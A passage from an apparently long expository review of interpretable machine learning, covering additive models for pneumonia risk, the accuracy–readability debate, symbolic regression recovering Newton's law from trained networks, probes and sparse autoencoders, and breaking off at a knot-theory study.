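The full model has 56 graphs, few enough for a doctor to review them all. Many match medical knowledge. For example, risk climbs steeply as a patient's breathing rate goes from 28 to 60 breaths a minute, and also when body temperature passes 40.5°C. The asthma graph again shows a lower risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lower the predicted risk, a pattern nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, like those with asthma, seek help earlier and get more intensive treatment, but they present this as something to investigate.

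The graph for heart rate is high for very slow hearts (10 to 30 beats a minute) and very fast ones (125 to 200), and level in between. No patient had a recorded heart rate between 40 and 120, so the algorithm drew the level part across a gap in the data, even though it looks like a medical finding. For 91% of patients the entry was zero, apparently because whoever compiled the data counted everything in that range as normal and entered a zero for it. If a hospital started to enter real measurements, such as 80 beats a minute, the model would use a part of the curve that was not based on any patient's data. A test set with the same zeros would not reveal this problem.

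In the age graph, the contribution is −0.27 up to about age 50. It then rises, slowly at first and then faster, reaching zero at 70, +0.20 at 82 and +0.35 at 86. There are small jumps at 67 and 86, and a drop after 100. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump may be due to retirement, which can change people's activity and health insurance. The second might mean that doctors treat the very old differently, or it might be an artefact. They think the drop after 100 is probably not real, because very few patients are that old and the error bars are wide. These explanations are guesses until someone checks them on other data, but no one would have known to look for them if the jumps had been hidden inside a model made of a thousand trees.

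### One patient's risk

To get a prediction, one reads a value off each graph and adds them up. A baseline risk of 10%, close to the death rate in these data, corresponds to log odds of

log(0.1 / 0.9) = −2.197.

An 86-year-old who is average in every other respect has log odds of −2.197 + 0.35 = −1.847, and the risk is

p = 1 / (1 + e^1.847) = 13.6%.

For a 50-year-old, the same calculation gives −2.197 − 0.27 = −2.467, or a risk of 7.8%. If both patients also have a fever above 41.5°C, which adds about 1 to the log-odds, the older patient's risk rises from 13.6% to 30.0% and the younger one's from 7.8% to 18.7%. The fever multiplies both patients' odds by e, or about 2.7, but it adds 16 percentage points to the older patient's risk and 11 to the younger one's. The graphs show log-odds, so a doctor who reads them as percentages will misjudge how much a fever raises each patient's risk.

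The calculation accounts exactly for the model's output. But curing the fever would not necessarily bring the risk back down to 13.6%, because the fever may be a sign of a serious infection that would remain.

### Changing a graph, and what that cannot repair

A doctor who distrusts the asthma graph can delete it, which sets its contribution to zero for everyone, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. The other 55 graphs stay as they are. A standard procedure can remove the drop after age 100 by replacing any falling stretch of the curve with its average, so that the curve never falls.

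In the talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana advises keeping a suspicious feature during training, letting the model become as biased as it can, and editing the graph afterwards, rather than removing the feature beforehand, because other features can stand in for the missing one. Suppose that asthma lowers the log odds by 0.4 in the records, that 60% of patients who wheeze have asthma, and that only 10% of the others do. A model without the asthma feature will then give wheezing a contribution of about −0.4 × (0.6 − 0.1) = −0.2 in addition to wheezing's own effect, which puts the error in a feature that nobody suspects. If asthma stays in, most of the effect appears in the asthma graph, where a doctor can find it.

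Deleting the asthma graph removes most of the asthma effect, but not all of it. When two features are closely correlated, the algorithm may divide an effect between them fairly arbitrarily, so whatever share went to chronic lung disease remains, and whoever edits the model has to recognise that too. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing features and retraining the model will also change the remaining graphs.

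Redrawing the graph is harder. To decide how far above zero asthma should go, the doctor needs to know how many asthmatic patients would die without intensive care, and the hospital's records contain hardly any who went without it. In an interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana gives the example of a hospital that gives aspirin every day to all patients with a certain heart disease. If the staff always follow this policy, no method can learn from their records what would happen to a patient who did not get aspirin. Whoever edits the graph has to take the number from medical judgement or other studies instead of learning it from the data. This is probably better than leaving in a number known to be wrong.

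The editor can't use the test set to check the change either, because the test patients with asthma also went to intensive care and did well. The edited model will probably score slightly worse than the original, even if the edit would save lives.

An insurer who only wants to forecast deaths under current care should not edit the asthma graph. Caruana told the North Carolina Medical Journal that every model trained on medical data has learned roughly half a dozen things that are true in the data but wrong for the model's purpose. He bases this on long experience, not a count, and "every" is surely an exaggeration, but a single pneumonia model contained at least three plausible cases.

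### Does readability cost accuracy?

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* contains Rudin's best-known argument that a more accurate model need not be harder to understand, at least for tables of data with meaningful columns. She calls the common belief in this trade-off a myth. She reproduces a chart from DARPA, the American military research agency, showing accuracy falling as explainability rises. The chart has no numbers on its axes and is not based on data.

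She mainly argues that such charts assume a fixed dataset on which someone compares algorithms once. In practice, analysts look at a first model, find mistakes in the data, correct them and train again. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from records that included free-text trouble tickets and accounts of cables going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Reading the models and reprocessing the data improved the predictions far more, and the most accurate models the team found were short ones with meaningful features. This is a good reason to use readable models during development but a weaker reason to deploy one, since a team could use a readable model to clean its data and then train an opaque one on the result.

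Her second example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs, and the company keeps the formula secret. An algorithm called CORELS, which searches for the list of rules with the smallest value of

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules),

found a model with three rules that was about as accurate on data from Broward County in Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. With λ = 0.01, CORELS would add another rule only if it corrected at least 1% of the training cases. The short model also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If staff enter each of 130 inputs wrongly 1% of the time, 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

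This result reflects poorly on COMPAS, but experts designed COMPAS by hand, so the comparison is little evidence of what the best machine learning could do. Rudin also cites better evidence from studies in which standard machine learning methods predicted re-arrest about as well as readable ones. She acknowledges that readable models take more effort to build, because they require knowledge of the subject and finding the best short model is computationally hard.

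The readmission study supports her at a much larger scale. Caruana and colleagues trained on 195,901 patients with 3,956 features each and tested on 100,823 patients from the following year. The additive model with pairs reached an AUC of 0.7833, against 0.7835 for boosted trees, a difference too small to matter in practice. But this model had over 4,000 graphs, more than any doctor will read, so Caruana and colleagues showed the six largest contributions for each of three patients. The first patient had a predicted risk of 93%. The top items made sense: 40 earlier stays in hospital, 19 of them in the past year, and large doses of an antibiotic and a heart drug. Yet the six contributions add up to only 1.49, while this patient's log odds are 4.95 above the average patient's. The other 70% of the difference came from smaller terms. A model like this is readable in the sense that someone can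 look up any part of it, but nobody can check all of it as they could with the pneumonia model.

The 1990s dataset on which a neural network beat logistic regression, with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.77, is weaker evidence against Rudin than it seems, because an additive model with curves and pairs of features might have closed much of the gap. By choosing logistic regression, which it could inspect, the project ranked 9 fewer pairs of patients correctly in every hundred. On the 14,199 pneumonia patients, part of the additive model's advantage over logistic regression came from the shapes of its curves. Experts had divided age and other measurements into ranges for the logistic regression, and when Caruana and colleagues gave the additive model the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

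### Newer comparisons on tables of data

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) criticises many comparisons for using only a handful of datasets that the researchers picked themselves. The widest survey is by Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*. They collected 143 papers that had tried both kinds of model on the same real data, 430 datasets in all, and found that neither kind consistently did better. Networks tended to do better on larger datasets and on those with more features, though their advantage shrank over the years. The survey used the best result that a paper reported for each kind of model on each dataset, so the results may favour whichever kind the original researchers tuned harder. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, ran their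 own tests on 20 datasets and also found additive models competitive with opaque ones.

The EBM did less well in a tougher test, *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers kept the 51 of 1,053 datasets that met their standards and invited the developers of each method to help set it up. They rated the methods on the Elo scale, which comes from chess, with an untuned random forest fixed at 1,000 points. When several tuned versions of each method were combined, the EBM scored 1,292 and the best method, a neural network called RealMLP, scored 1,569. That 277-point gap means RealMLP should beat the EBM on about 83% of datasets. Without tuning, the EBM scored 1,202, practically the same as LightGBM, a popular program for boosted trees, at 1,206.

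On an average dataset, the best of all the methods made an error 14.4% smaller than the tuned EBM's, and RealMLP's error was 6.4% smaller. A 14.4% reduction in error would raise an AUC of 0.857 to about 0.878. This overstates what a user would lose by choosing the EBM, because nobody knows in advance which method will be the best on a new dataset. But the gap is larger than the differences in the pneumonia study, and it would matter in some applications. Caruana's claim in his talk that the trade-off is "no longer true for tabular data" is therefore slightly too strong.

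Tabular foundation models have probably widened the gap. Developers train these large networks once, in advance. An analyst then gives the network a whole training table along with the new cases, and it returns predictions without further training. In the tests by Erickson and colleagues, one called TabPFNv2 beat all the other methods by a wide margin on the 33 datasets small enough for it (at most 10,000 training rows). Two of the researchers also helped develop TabPFNv2, but the team published its data and code so that others could check the results. Additive models had held up best against ordinary networks on small tables. The developers of a successor, *TabPFN-3* (2026), tested it on all 51 datasets, including tables of up to 100,000 rows, so size is now much less of an obstacle.

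All these tests use a random split, so they measure accuracy only on data like the training data. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested models under one type of distribution shift. They first ran their own additive model with pairs on 300 datasets, where it came 11th of 29 methods at predicting numbers and 7th of 32 at predicting categories. Then, for a number of datasets, they removed a connected region, trained on the rest, and tested on the removed region. An optimisation program chose the regions to make the task as hard as possible. On 18 of the 22 datasets kept for the final comparison, the additive model lost less accuracy than LightGBM. The average advantage was 0.247 in R².

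Two datasets account for more than half of that total, and the median advantage is only 0.12. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared their model with just one rival, and they tested only cases where the relation between features and target stays the same and the model has to fill a gap. Their results therefore don't apply to shortcuts like surgical ink, where that relation changes. Within those limits, the experiment is decent evidence that a smooth additive model can be more accurate once conditions change, even if it ranks a few places lower in an ordinary test.

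### Readable in principle and readable in practice

The accuracy of an additive model depends partly on how wiggly its graphs are allowed to be. Caruana and colleagues also fitted smoother curves to the pneumonia data. These showed the broad trends but missed details, and their accuracy was closer to that of logistic regression. Dimitriadis and colleagues found the opposite problem in their own graphs. Some had steep hills and valleys in regions with no data, which a reader could easily mistake for real findings.

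Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that pair graphs from methods such as the EBM are often too irregular to compare with what experts know. He replaces each one with a single lopsided hill, a shape that a few numbers describe completely. On six datasets, his models came close to the accuracy of additive models with unrestricted pairs. So even among models regarded as readable, making the graphs easier to check against expert knowledge may mean giving up a little accuracy.

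The choice of readable model matters even more. *XNNTab* (2025) compares several on seven datasets using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a model finds the cases in each category without raising false alarms. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.358, a single decision tree 0.932, and XGBoost, another boosted-tree program, 0.974. Someone who tried only logistic regression would have concluded that readable models perform far worse. On a second dataset, the best readable model scored 0.878 and XGBoost 0.942, so choosing a good readable model doesn't always eliminate the gap.

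According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models fall behind when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of many features, and deep networks generally do best where data are plentiful. Images and text meet both conditions. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, and a curve relating any one pixel's brightness to the outcome would be useless, because a tumour can appear anywhere and a pixel's brightness means nothing without the surrounding pixels. Modelling pairs of pixels would not solve the problem, since there are about 1.26 billion pairs and a tumour's outline involves far more than two pixels. In text, a single "not" can reverse the meaning of several words that follow it.

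Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, but she maintains that researchers can build some forms of interpretability into a vision model without losing accuracy. For example, the model can compare parts of a new picture with parts of pictures from its training data. A doctor can examine such a comparison and disagree with it. But a deep network still determines which parts count as similar, and no one can read that network the way they can read the graph for asthma.

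## Can a law of nature be recovered from a trained network?

A deep network may have learned a pattern that can be written in one line of algebra, even if nobody can interpret the network itself. Researchers can look for such a pattern by feeding the network many inputs, recording its outputs, and using symbolic regression to search for a short formula that reproduces them. Much of the testing has been on gravity, because the correct law is already known.

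### Searching for a formula

Ordinary regression starts from a fixed form, such as a straight line, and adjusts the coefficients. Symbolic regression also searches for the form. A program builds formulas from variables, constants and permitted operations, such as addition and division. It can't try them all, since ten symbols make ten billion strings of length ten, though most are not valid formulas. It also can't improve the form through many tiny adjustments, as training does with a network's weights, because there are no intermediate steps between one operation and another.

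Most programs imitate evolution instead:

1. Generate a population of random formulas.
2. For each one, measure its error on the data and count its symbols.
3. Discard most of the poor formulas and copy the better ones with changes. A mutation might turn 1/(r + r) into 1/(r × r), and a crossover swaps parts of two formulas.
4. Tune the constants in the new formulas and go back to step 2.

At the end, the user gets a list of the best formulas, one for each length. Programs such as Pat Langley's BACON searched data for equations as early as the 1970s. The evolutionary version became widely known in 2009, when Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson presented the program later called Eureqa. They recorded the motion of devices such as a double pendulum, and the program found formulas for conserved quantities such as energy.

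Length matters because a small error is not enough to identify a law. Suppose someone measures forces of 1, 0.25 and 0.0625 at distances 1, 2 and 4. The formula 1/r² fits all three exactly, but so does

0.21875r² − 1.40625r + 2.1875,

since a quadratic can pass through any three such points. At distance 8, 1/r² gives 0.016 and the quadratic gives 4.94, about 300 times as much. The quadratic also fails between the measurements. At distance 3 it gives −0.06, so the attraction would briefly turn into repulsion.

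If every number, variable and operation counts as one symbol, 1/(r × r) has five symbols and the quadratic has at least nine. PySR, an open-source program, scores each formula by how much it reduces the error compared with the next shorter one, divided by the number of symbols it adds. The quadratic would score zero because it is longer than 1/r² but doesn't reduce the error. This rule picks the right formula here only because the true law is short. A fourth measurement at distance 8 would be much better evidence than a formula's length.

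### Newton's law from solar-system data

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues applied PySR to a network trained on solar system data. They took the positions and velocities of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) from NASA's Horizons service, at half-hour steps from 1980 to 2013. They trained the network on the first 30 years, about one orbit of Saturn, and kept the last three for checking. They did not give the network the bodies' masses.

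Their model was a graph network, which represents each body as a point and each pair of bodies as a link. With 31 bodies there are 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 links. One small neural network, the same for every link, takes the displacement between two bodies and an adjustable number for each body, and outputs an arrow. To get the acceleration of body i, the model adds up the arrows from the other 30 bodies and divides by that body's own number:

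aᵢ = (Σⱼ fᵢⱼ) / vᵢ.

This has the same form as Newton's second law, a = F/m, with the arrows f as forces and the numbers v as masses. Training adjusts both until the accelerations match the data. Doubling every f and every v would leave the accelerations unchanged, so Lemos and colleagues set the Sun's v to 1.

The trained model's squared relative error was about 0.2%, which means that a typical acceleration was off by 4 or 5%. The orbits it simulated drifted away from the real ones after several months. Lemos and colleagues then detached the small network that computes the arrows, ran it on 500 new examples of two bodies, and had PySR fit the outputs using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Of more than 100 million formulas, the one with the best score was

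**F** = −G M₁M₂ **r** / r³,

where **r** is the displacement and r its length. The size of the force is therefore G M₁M₂/r², which is Newton's law of gravitation.

They could have run symbolic regression directly on the orbits, but they expected this to take orders of magnitude longer. A neural network can fit forces and unknown masses together by small adjustments, while a formula search works by trial and error. The network also breaks the problem into smaller parts. The data contain only each body's total acceleration, to which 30 other bodies contribute, but the trained network contains a function for the force between two bodies, which has a much shorter formula than the total acceleration.

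The formula was more accurate than the network it came from. When Lemos and colleagues put it into the model in place of the small network and estimated the masses again, the average error in the masses fell from 9.1% to 1.6%. The simulated orbits were then as good as those from Newton's law with the correct masses. The model still estimated the masses of Mercury and Venus poorly, which makes physical sense. A body's own mass cancels out of its acceleration under gravity, so its mass can be inferred only from its pull on other bodies, and neither planet has a moon.

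The success depended on a good deal of built-in physics. Besides the second law, the model assumed that forces from different bodies add up and that two bodies pull on each other with equal and opposite forces. It used only relative positions, and the researchers rotated the whole system at random during training so that no direction was special. They also gave the formula search the distance r as a ready-made input. The method still had to find how the force depends on two masses and a distance. This is the central part of Newton's law of gravitation, so the result isn't trivial, but the model started with most of the rest of mechanics. Lemos and colleagues say that they could not have recovered the law without such assumptions, and that every discovery of a theory needs some. Someone studying an unknown force would have to guess which assumptions to make.

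The data were also unusually favourable. Horizons computes positions from orbital models rather than listing raw telescope readings. Astronomers have fitted those models to observations, and the models already include gravity.

### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

Vafa and colleagues built almost no physics into their transformer. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, treated the bins like words in a sentence, and trained the model to predict the next one. As described earlier, it predicted positions almost perfectly but did badly when they retrained it to output forces.

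They ran two force tests. In the first, they gave the network the true force at 1% of the positions in our own solar system and had it predict the rest. In the second, they trained it on 9,000 simulated systems, each with one star and one planet, and tested it on 1,000 others. They also gave it the force at two moments in each test system. Because the masses stay the same within a system, the network only had to learn how the force changes with distance. Even so, the five nonsensical formulas came from this second test.

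The details of those formulas probably mean little, because the search could use sines, cosines and exponentials, and it has to return something odd when predictions follow no short formula. But the search recovered Newton's law from the comparison model, so PySR alone does not explain the failure.

Vafa and colleagues also tested whether the solar systems were the problem, since a heavy sun hardly moves. They trained another transformer on ten million systems of two bodies with similar masses. This time the search returned F ∝ m₁/eʳ. This force does weaken with distance, but between distances 1 and 10 it falls by a factor of about 8,100 instead of the correct 100.

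### The inductive bias probe

Every learning method has an inductive bias, a tendency to generalize from a few examples in some ways and not others. Vafa and colleagues designed a test called the inductive bias probe to find out whether training on orbits had given the transformer a bias towards Newton's mechanics. The probe uses the idea of a state, the facts that determine what can happen next. For two bodies in orbit, these are their masses, relative position and relative velocity.

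The test is easiest to follow in their simplest example, a counter that moves along a line of five positions. It starts at position 1, and each move is right, left or stay. The sequences "right, right, left" and "stay, right" both end at position 2, so they lead to the same state. After training a network to predict the next move, the researchers proceed as follows:

1. They give each of the five positions a random label, 0 or 1.
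2. They retrain a copy of the network on 100 examples, each labelled according to the counter's position.
3. They record the copy's answers for other sequences.
4. They repeat this 100 times with new labels, starting from the original network each time.

Two measures summarise the answers:

- R-IB = P(same answer | same state)
- D-IB = 1 − P(same answer | different states)

A network that uses the position should give both example sequences the same answer, whatever the labels are. A network that always outputs 0 would also do this, so R-IB alone is not enough. D-IB detects such a network because the network also gives different positions the same answer. Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

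The table shows some of their results, including some for the board game Othello, where the state is the arrangement of pieces on the board. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a running summary.

| Network | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|
| Line of five positions: transformer, untrained | 0.268 | 0.742 |
| Line of five positions: transformer, trained on moves | 0.483 | 0.677 |
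| Line of five positions: LSTM, trained on moves | 0.782 | 0.921 |
| Othello: transformer, untrained | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Othello: transformer, trained on games | 0.703 | 0.624 |

The Othello transformer was trained on 20 million games, and its top move was legal 99.9% of the time. Yet it did no better on R-IB than an untrained network, and worse on D-IB. Part of the reason is that it tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. Its D-IB was 0.458 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 for pairs with different ones. It seems to have learned little about the board beyond what it needed to predict moves.

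R-IB and D-IB seem to have missed some of what the transformer learned about the board from games, though. In another test, Vafa and colleagues retrained networks to tell which player had more pieces on the board. The transformer that had trained on games was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from scratch.

In the orbit experiment, states vary continuously, so two of them are almost never identical. Vafa and colleagues therefore measured how similar the transformer's answers were for two orbits, and compared that with how similar the answers of a model that had the true state would be. The match was poor, and the transformer often gave similar answers for very different orbits and different answers for similar ones.

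To use the probe, a researcher has to specify the state in advance, which is impossible if nobody knows the law. Vafa describes a more modest purpose in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*. He hopes people will compare models and training methods on problems with known answers, and that success there will justify more confidence where the answer is unknown.

### Was it the design, the data or the test?

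*From Kepler to Newton* blames the design of the network. A network that treats coordinates as words starts training with no information about which bins are neighbours, so it has to learn from data that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. The Stanford team searched the internal representation of the network that Vafa and colleagues had released for a direction along which the bins lined up in order. The best direction accounted for only 86% of the variation in the true coordinates. Without a good map of positions, a network can't accurately calculate distances or the forces that depend on them.

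In smaller experiments with waves, the quality of this map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × D^(−1.15) × V^(1.33),

where D is the amount of training data and V is the number of bins. Doubling the number of bins multiplies the error by about 2.5, and it takes 2.2 times as much data to make up for that. In larger runs, extra data helped less and less. Using fewer bins worked much better.

The team then dropped the bins and gave the network plain coordinates. At first, its small errors built up until planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding noise to the positions during training taught it to correct such errors. With the right amount of noise, it predicted better than the best networks with bins, regardless of the amount of data.

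But the network still did not represent forces precisely until the team limited it to the last two positions. The reason lies in a standard approximation. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line at constant speed. The missing quantity is the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. A network given only two positions has to compute the acceleration, but one given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse and continue the curve.

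The team checked this with linear probes, which here are weighted sums of the network's internal activity fitted to a known quantity. With two positions, the probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the dimensions of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.9. With 100 positions, the R² was about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the ellipse's dimensions. The ellipse-fitting network made better long-range predictions because having more positions made it less sensitive to noise, so choosing the most accurate network would have meant choosing Kepler's description of the orbits over Newton's.

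All the orbits in this experiment go around one fixed sun with the same mass, so the network could not learn how force depends on mass. The team also had to know what force was before they could look for it. They did not repeat the retraining test that the original transformer failed.

In another result, *JEPA-Anything* (2026) reports that the internal frequencies of a model trained on simulated positions and velocities varied with the size of the orbit, a, as a^(−1.4991). This is very close to Kepler's third law, which gives an exponent of −1.5. It is weaker evidence of Newton's law of gravitation, because one can get the frequency of an orbit by timing it, so a model can satisfy Kepler's law without representing any force.

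Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that the test is at fault, because retraining changes a network and may destroy the knowledge that researchers are trying to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged and used a linear probe to read off the forces. On 50 sets of orbits outside the training range, the correlation with the true forces was 0.91. After they retrained the network in the same way as Vafa and colleagues, the correlation was 0.05. A linear probe on the raw coordinates reached only 0.45, so the network must have computed something useful from them.

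Internò and colleagues also found that retraining weakened the network's representation of speed and distance but not of mass. They attribute this to narrow retraining data in which every star has the same mass. This could explain the failure in our own solar system, which has only one star. It explains the five odd formulas less well, because those came from a network retrained on thousands of systems whose stars ranged from 0.5 to 5 times the Sun's mass.

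The formula recovered from the unchanged network also differed somewhat from Newton's law. The probe's predictions were off by 24.5% on average. Symbolic regression on those predictions gave 1/r² plus an extra term that depends on the distance and the star's mass, but not the planet's mass. In Newton's law, both masses multiply 1/r².

Internò and colleagues also show that retraining can make a network look better than it is. They studied networks that simulate an exploding star poorly. Linear probes on the unchanged networks recovered little information about the energy of the gas, with correlations of about 0.2 at best. Retraining raised the correlation to 0.71, presumably because the network learned to predict the energy during the test.

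In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept a retraining test but changed the network's design. Their transformers were about the same size as the original and also used bins. For each of 16 test cases, they retrained the network on 25 known forces and scored its predicted directions by the cosine of their angle to the true ones (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle). The plain network averaged 0.337. A version that predicted positions relative to the star, and was also trained to predict how its internal activity would change from one moment to the next, averaged 0.544 and beat the plain network in 13 of the 16 cases.

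The test was the same for both networks, so it can't fully explain the original failure. But a cosine of 0.544 corresponds to an error of 57 degrees, which is still poor. The comparison also rests on one training run per design and covers only the direction of the force, which does not depend on the masses.

In another experiment, Christou and colleagues trained the plain network to predict angular momentum as well as positions. Over five training runs, this reduced its average position error by 84% but again did not reliably improve the forces it learned.

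On this evidence, the design of the network and its training goal were probably the main cause, and the retraining test made the result look worse than it was. A shortage of data is the least likely explanation, since the original transformer trained on 20 billion tokens. None of these studies ran the experiment that would settle the matter, which is to train a network on plain coordinates and recent positions, with stars and planets of many different masses, and then see whether symbolic regression recovers the full law from its forces. Lemos and colleagues also had an advantage over the transformer studies because they had built a place for the force into their model, so they knew exactly which part to analyse.

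### Nuclear physics, and networks made of curves

Theory is less tidy in nuclear physics than it is for orbits. In *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei, such as the energy that binds them together, from the numbers of protons and neutrons. When they reduced the networks' internal representations to a few dimensions, the proton and neutron numbers lay along a spiral, and some internal features resembled terms of a formula for binding energy that physicists developed in the 1930s. So a network can contain recognisable pieces of a theory even when nobody extracts a complete law from it. The researchers recognised these pieces because they already knew the theory.

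Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, or KANs, are an attempt to make the network itself readable, so that a separate formula search becomes less necessary. An ordinary network has a number on each connection and a fixed function in each unit. A KAN has an adjustable curve on each connection, and its units only add. Newton's law needs just four curves:

m₁m₂/r² = exp(log m₁ + log m₂ − 2 log r).

A unit adds the outputs of three curves, one for each variable, and a fourth curve applies the exponential to the sum. After training, a user can plot the curves, remove those that are almost flat, and replace any they recognise with the matching function. This is similar to reading an additive model, except that the sum goes through further curves.

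The name comes from a theorem that Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved in the 1950s. They showed that any continuous function of several variables on a bounded region can be built from addition and continuous functions of one variable. But these one-variable functions can be extremely jagged, so the theorem does not guarantee that a readable network exists for every problem.

The main limitation of KANs is scale. Two layers of 100 units have 10,000 curves between them, too many for anyone to inspect, and the curves in later layers act on unnamed mixtures of variables. Ziming Liu, who also led the work on Kepler and Newton, introduced KANs with colleagues in 2024. They reported that a KAN usually trained about ten times more slowly than an ordinary network with the same number of parameters. For now, KANs seem best suited to problems with a handful of variables, where ordinary symbolic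 regression is also practical.

### Formulas a model may already know

Some newer systems use large language models to propose formulas. Their successes are harder to judge, because Newton's law appears in many textbooks and a model may reproduce it from its training data. LLM-SRBench, a 2025 set of test problems, guards against this by rewriting some known equations in unfamiliar forms and adding invented terms to others. The best system in the original tests found the right formula for 31.5% of the problems, though newer models may do better.

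A language model may fail to apply a formula even when the formula was in its training data. Vafa and colleagues gave three leading language models of mid-2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, without saying that those ten values were forces. Newton's law of gravitation must have been in the training data of all three models, but most of their predictions for the other positions were poor, and symbolic regression did not recover the law from those predictions. The experiment covered only five solar systems.

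*DiscoverPhysics* (2026) tests language models in simulated worlds with altered laws of physics, so that they can't simply recite textbook laws. The model plans experiments and then has to state the world's rules. In one world, gravity weakens as 1/r instead of the textbook 1/r², only one of the 26 particles attracts the others, and a constant force pushes particles north. Given 16 rounds of experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly reported 1/r and explicitly ruled out 1/r². But it claimed that all 26 particles attract one another, and it missed the northward force. A judge compared its account with the true rules and gave it 4 out of 10.

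## Has reading a trained model taught scientists anything new?

In the gravity studies, researchers looked for a law that physicists already knew. Since 2021, researchers have also read networks trained on problems in mathematics, drug discovery, genetics and medicine whose answers nobody knew. They usually tried to find out which inputs or internal features a network relied on, rather than a complete formula, and then worked out the rest themselves.

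### Attribution

Attribution gives each input a score for how much it contributed to an output. The simplest method uses derivatives:

1. Give the trained network an example and record its prediction.
2. For each input, calculate how fast the network's error would change if that input changed very slightly. Training software calculates derivatives anyway, so this takes little extra work.
3. Ignore the signs and average the results over many examples.

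In symbols, the score of input i over N examples is

rᵢ = (1/N) Σ |∂L/∂xᵢ|,

where L is the penalty for a wrong prediction. The score depends on the units. Entering a length in millimetres instead of metres makes its score a thousand times smaller, so researchers first put all the inputs on a common scale. Derivatives also miss effects that have levelled off. If a model's risk estimate jumps when a fever passes 40.5°C and stays level above that, the derivative at 41.5°C is zero, even though the fever accounts for the whole jump.

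Other methods compare the output with and without an input, but the difference can depend on which other inputs are present. Suppose a network predicts how strongly a protein binds to a piece of DNA, and two letters of the DNA matter. The output is 0 with neither letter, 1 with only the first, 0 with only the second, and 5 with both. The first letter adds 1 if it goes in first and 5 if it goes in second. Its Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, is the average over both orders, (1 + 5)/2 = 3. The second letter gets (0 + 4)/2 = 2, and the two values add up to the full output of 5.

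Twenty inputs can be added in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ different orders, so in practice programs approximate Shapley values. Users also have to decide how to represent an absent input. For DNA, a common reference is the same sequence with its letters shuffled.

### Probes

A network for medical images or DNA may turn its raw input into thousands of internal numbers before it produces an answer. Researchers use a probe to find out whether these numbers contain a particular piece of information:

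1. Run the network on examples for which the property is known, such as the length of a DNA fragment, and record the activity h of one layer.
2. Fit a small model to that activity, often just a weighted sum w·h + b, to predict the property.
3. Test it on new examples.
4. Fit the same small model to the raw input, to see how much of the success is due to the network.

Without the last step, scientists may credit the network for information that was already easy to read from the input, as was partly true of the forces in the orbit experiments.

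A probe can read a property that the network does not use. Suppose a layer has two units, one holding the length of a DNA fragment and the other its degree of chemical marking, and the network's output is twice the marking value. A probe will read the length perfectly, but changing the length would not change the output.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers must choose a property before they can probe for it, but they can use a sparse autoencoder to look for features they haven't specified. They need this tool because single units often can't be interpreted on their own. A network can store more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction in the layer's activity, so one unit takes part in many features.

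Suppose a layer with two units stores three features along the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. An activity of (−1, 1.73) could then be the second feature with a strength of 2. It could also be the first with a strength of 1, the second with 3 and the third with 1, because equal amounts of all three cancel out. The sparse autoencoder settles such cases by preferring explanations with few active features. It works as follows:

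1. Record the activity h of a layer for a very large number of inputs.
2. Train an encoder that turns h into a long list of feature strengths a₁, a₂, … and sets all but the largest few to zero.
3. Train a decoder along with it that rebuilds the activity as ĥ = b + Σ aₖdₖ, where dₖ is the direction of feature k. Training makes the squared difference between h and ĥ as small as possible.
4. Look at the inputs that activate each feature and try to work out what they have in common.
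5. Use attribution to score how much each feature contributes to the network's output.

The method finds the directions without labels, but people name them in step 4. People can only recognise what they think to check, and allowing a different number of features may produce a different list.

### Knots

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in space, like a tangled string with its ends joined. An invariant is a quantity that stays the same however one moves the loop without cutting it. One invariant, the signature σ, is a whole number calculated by algebra. Others are volumes and lengths measured in the space around the knot, which for most knots has a natural curved geometry called hyperbolic. Before 2021, nobody knew of a connection between this geometry and the signature.

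For *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies, Veličković and colleagues, 2021), a team including DeepMind researchers and mathematicians from Oxford and Sydney trained a small network to predict the signature of randomly sampled knots from a list of geometric measurements. On new knots, the network was right 78% of the time, against a baseline of 25%, and it was never off by more than 2.

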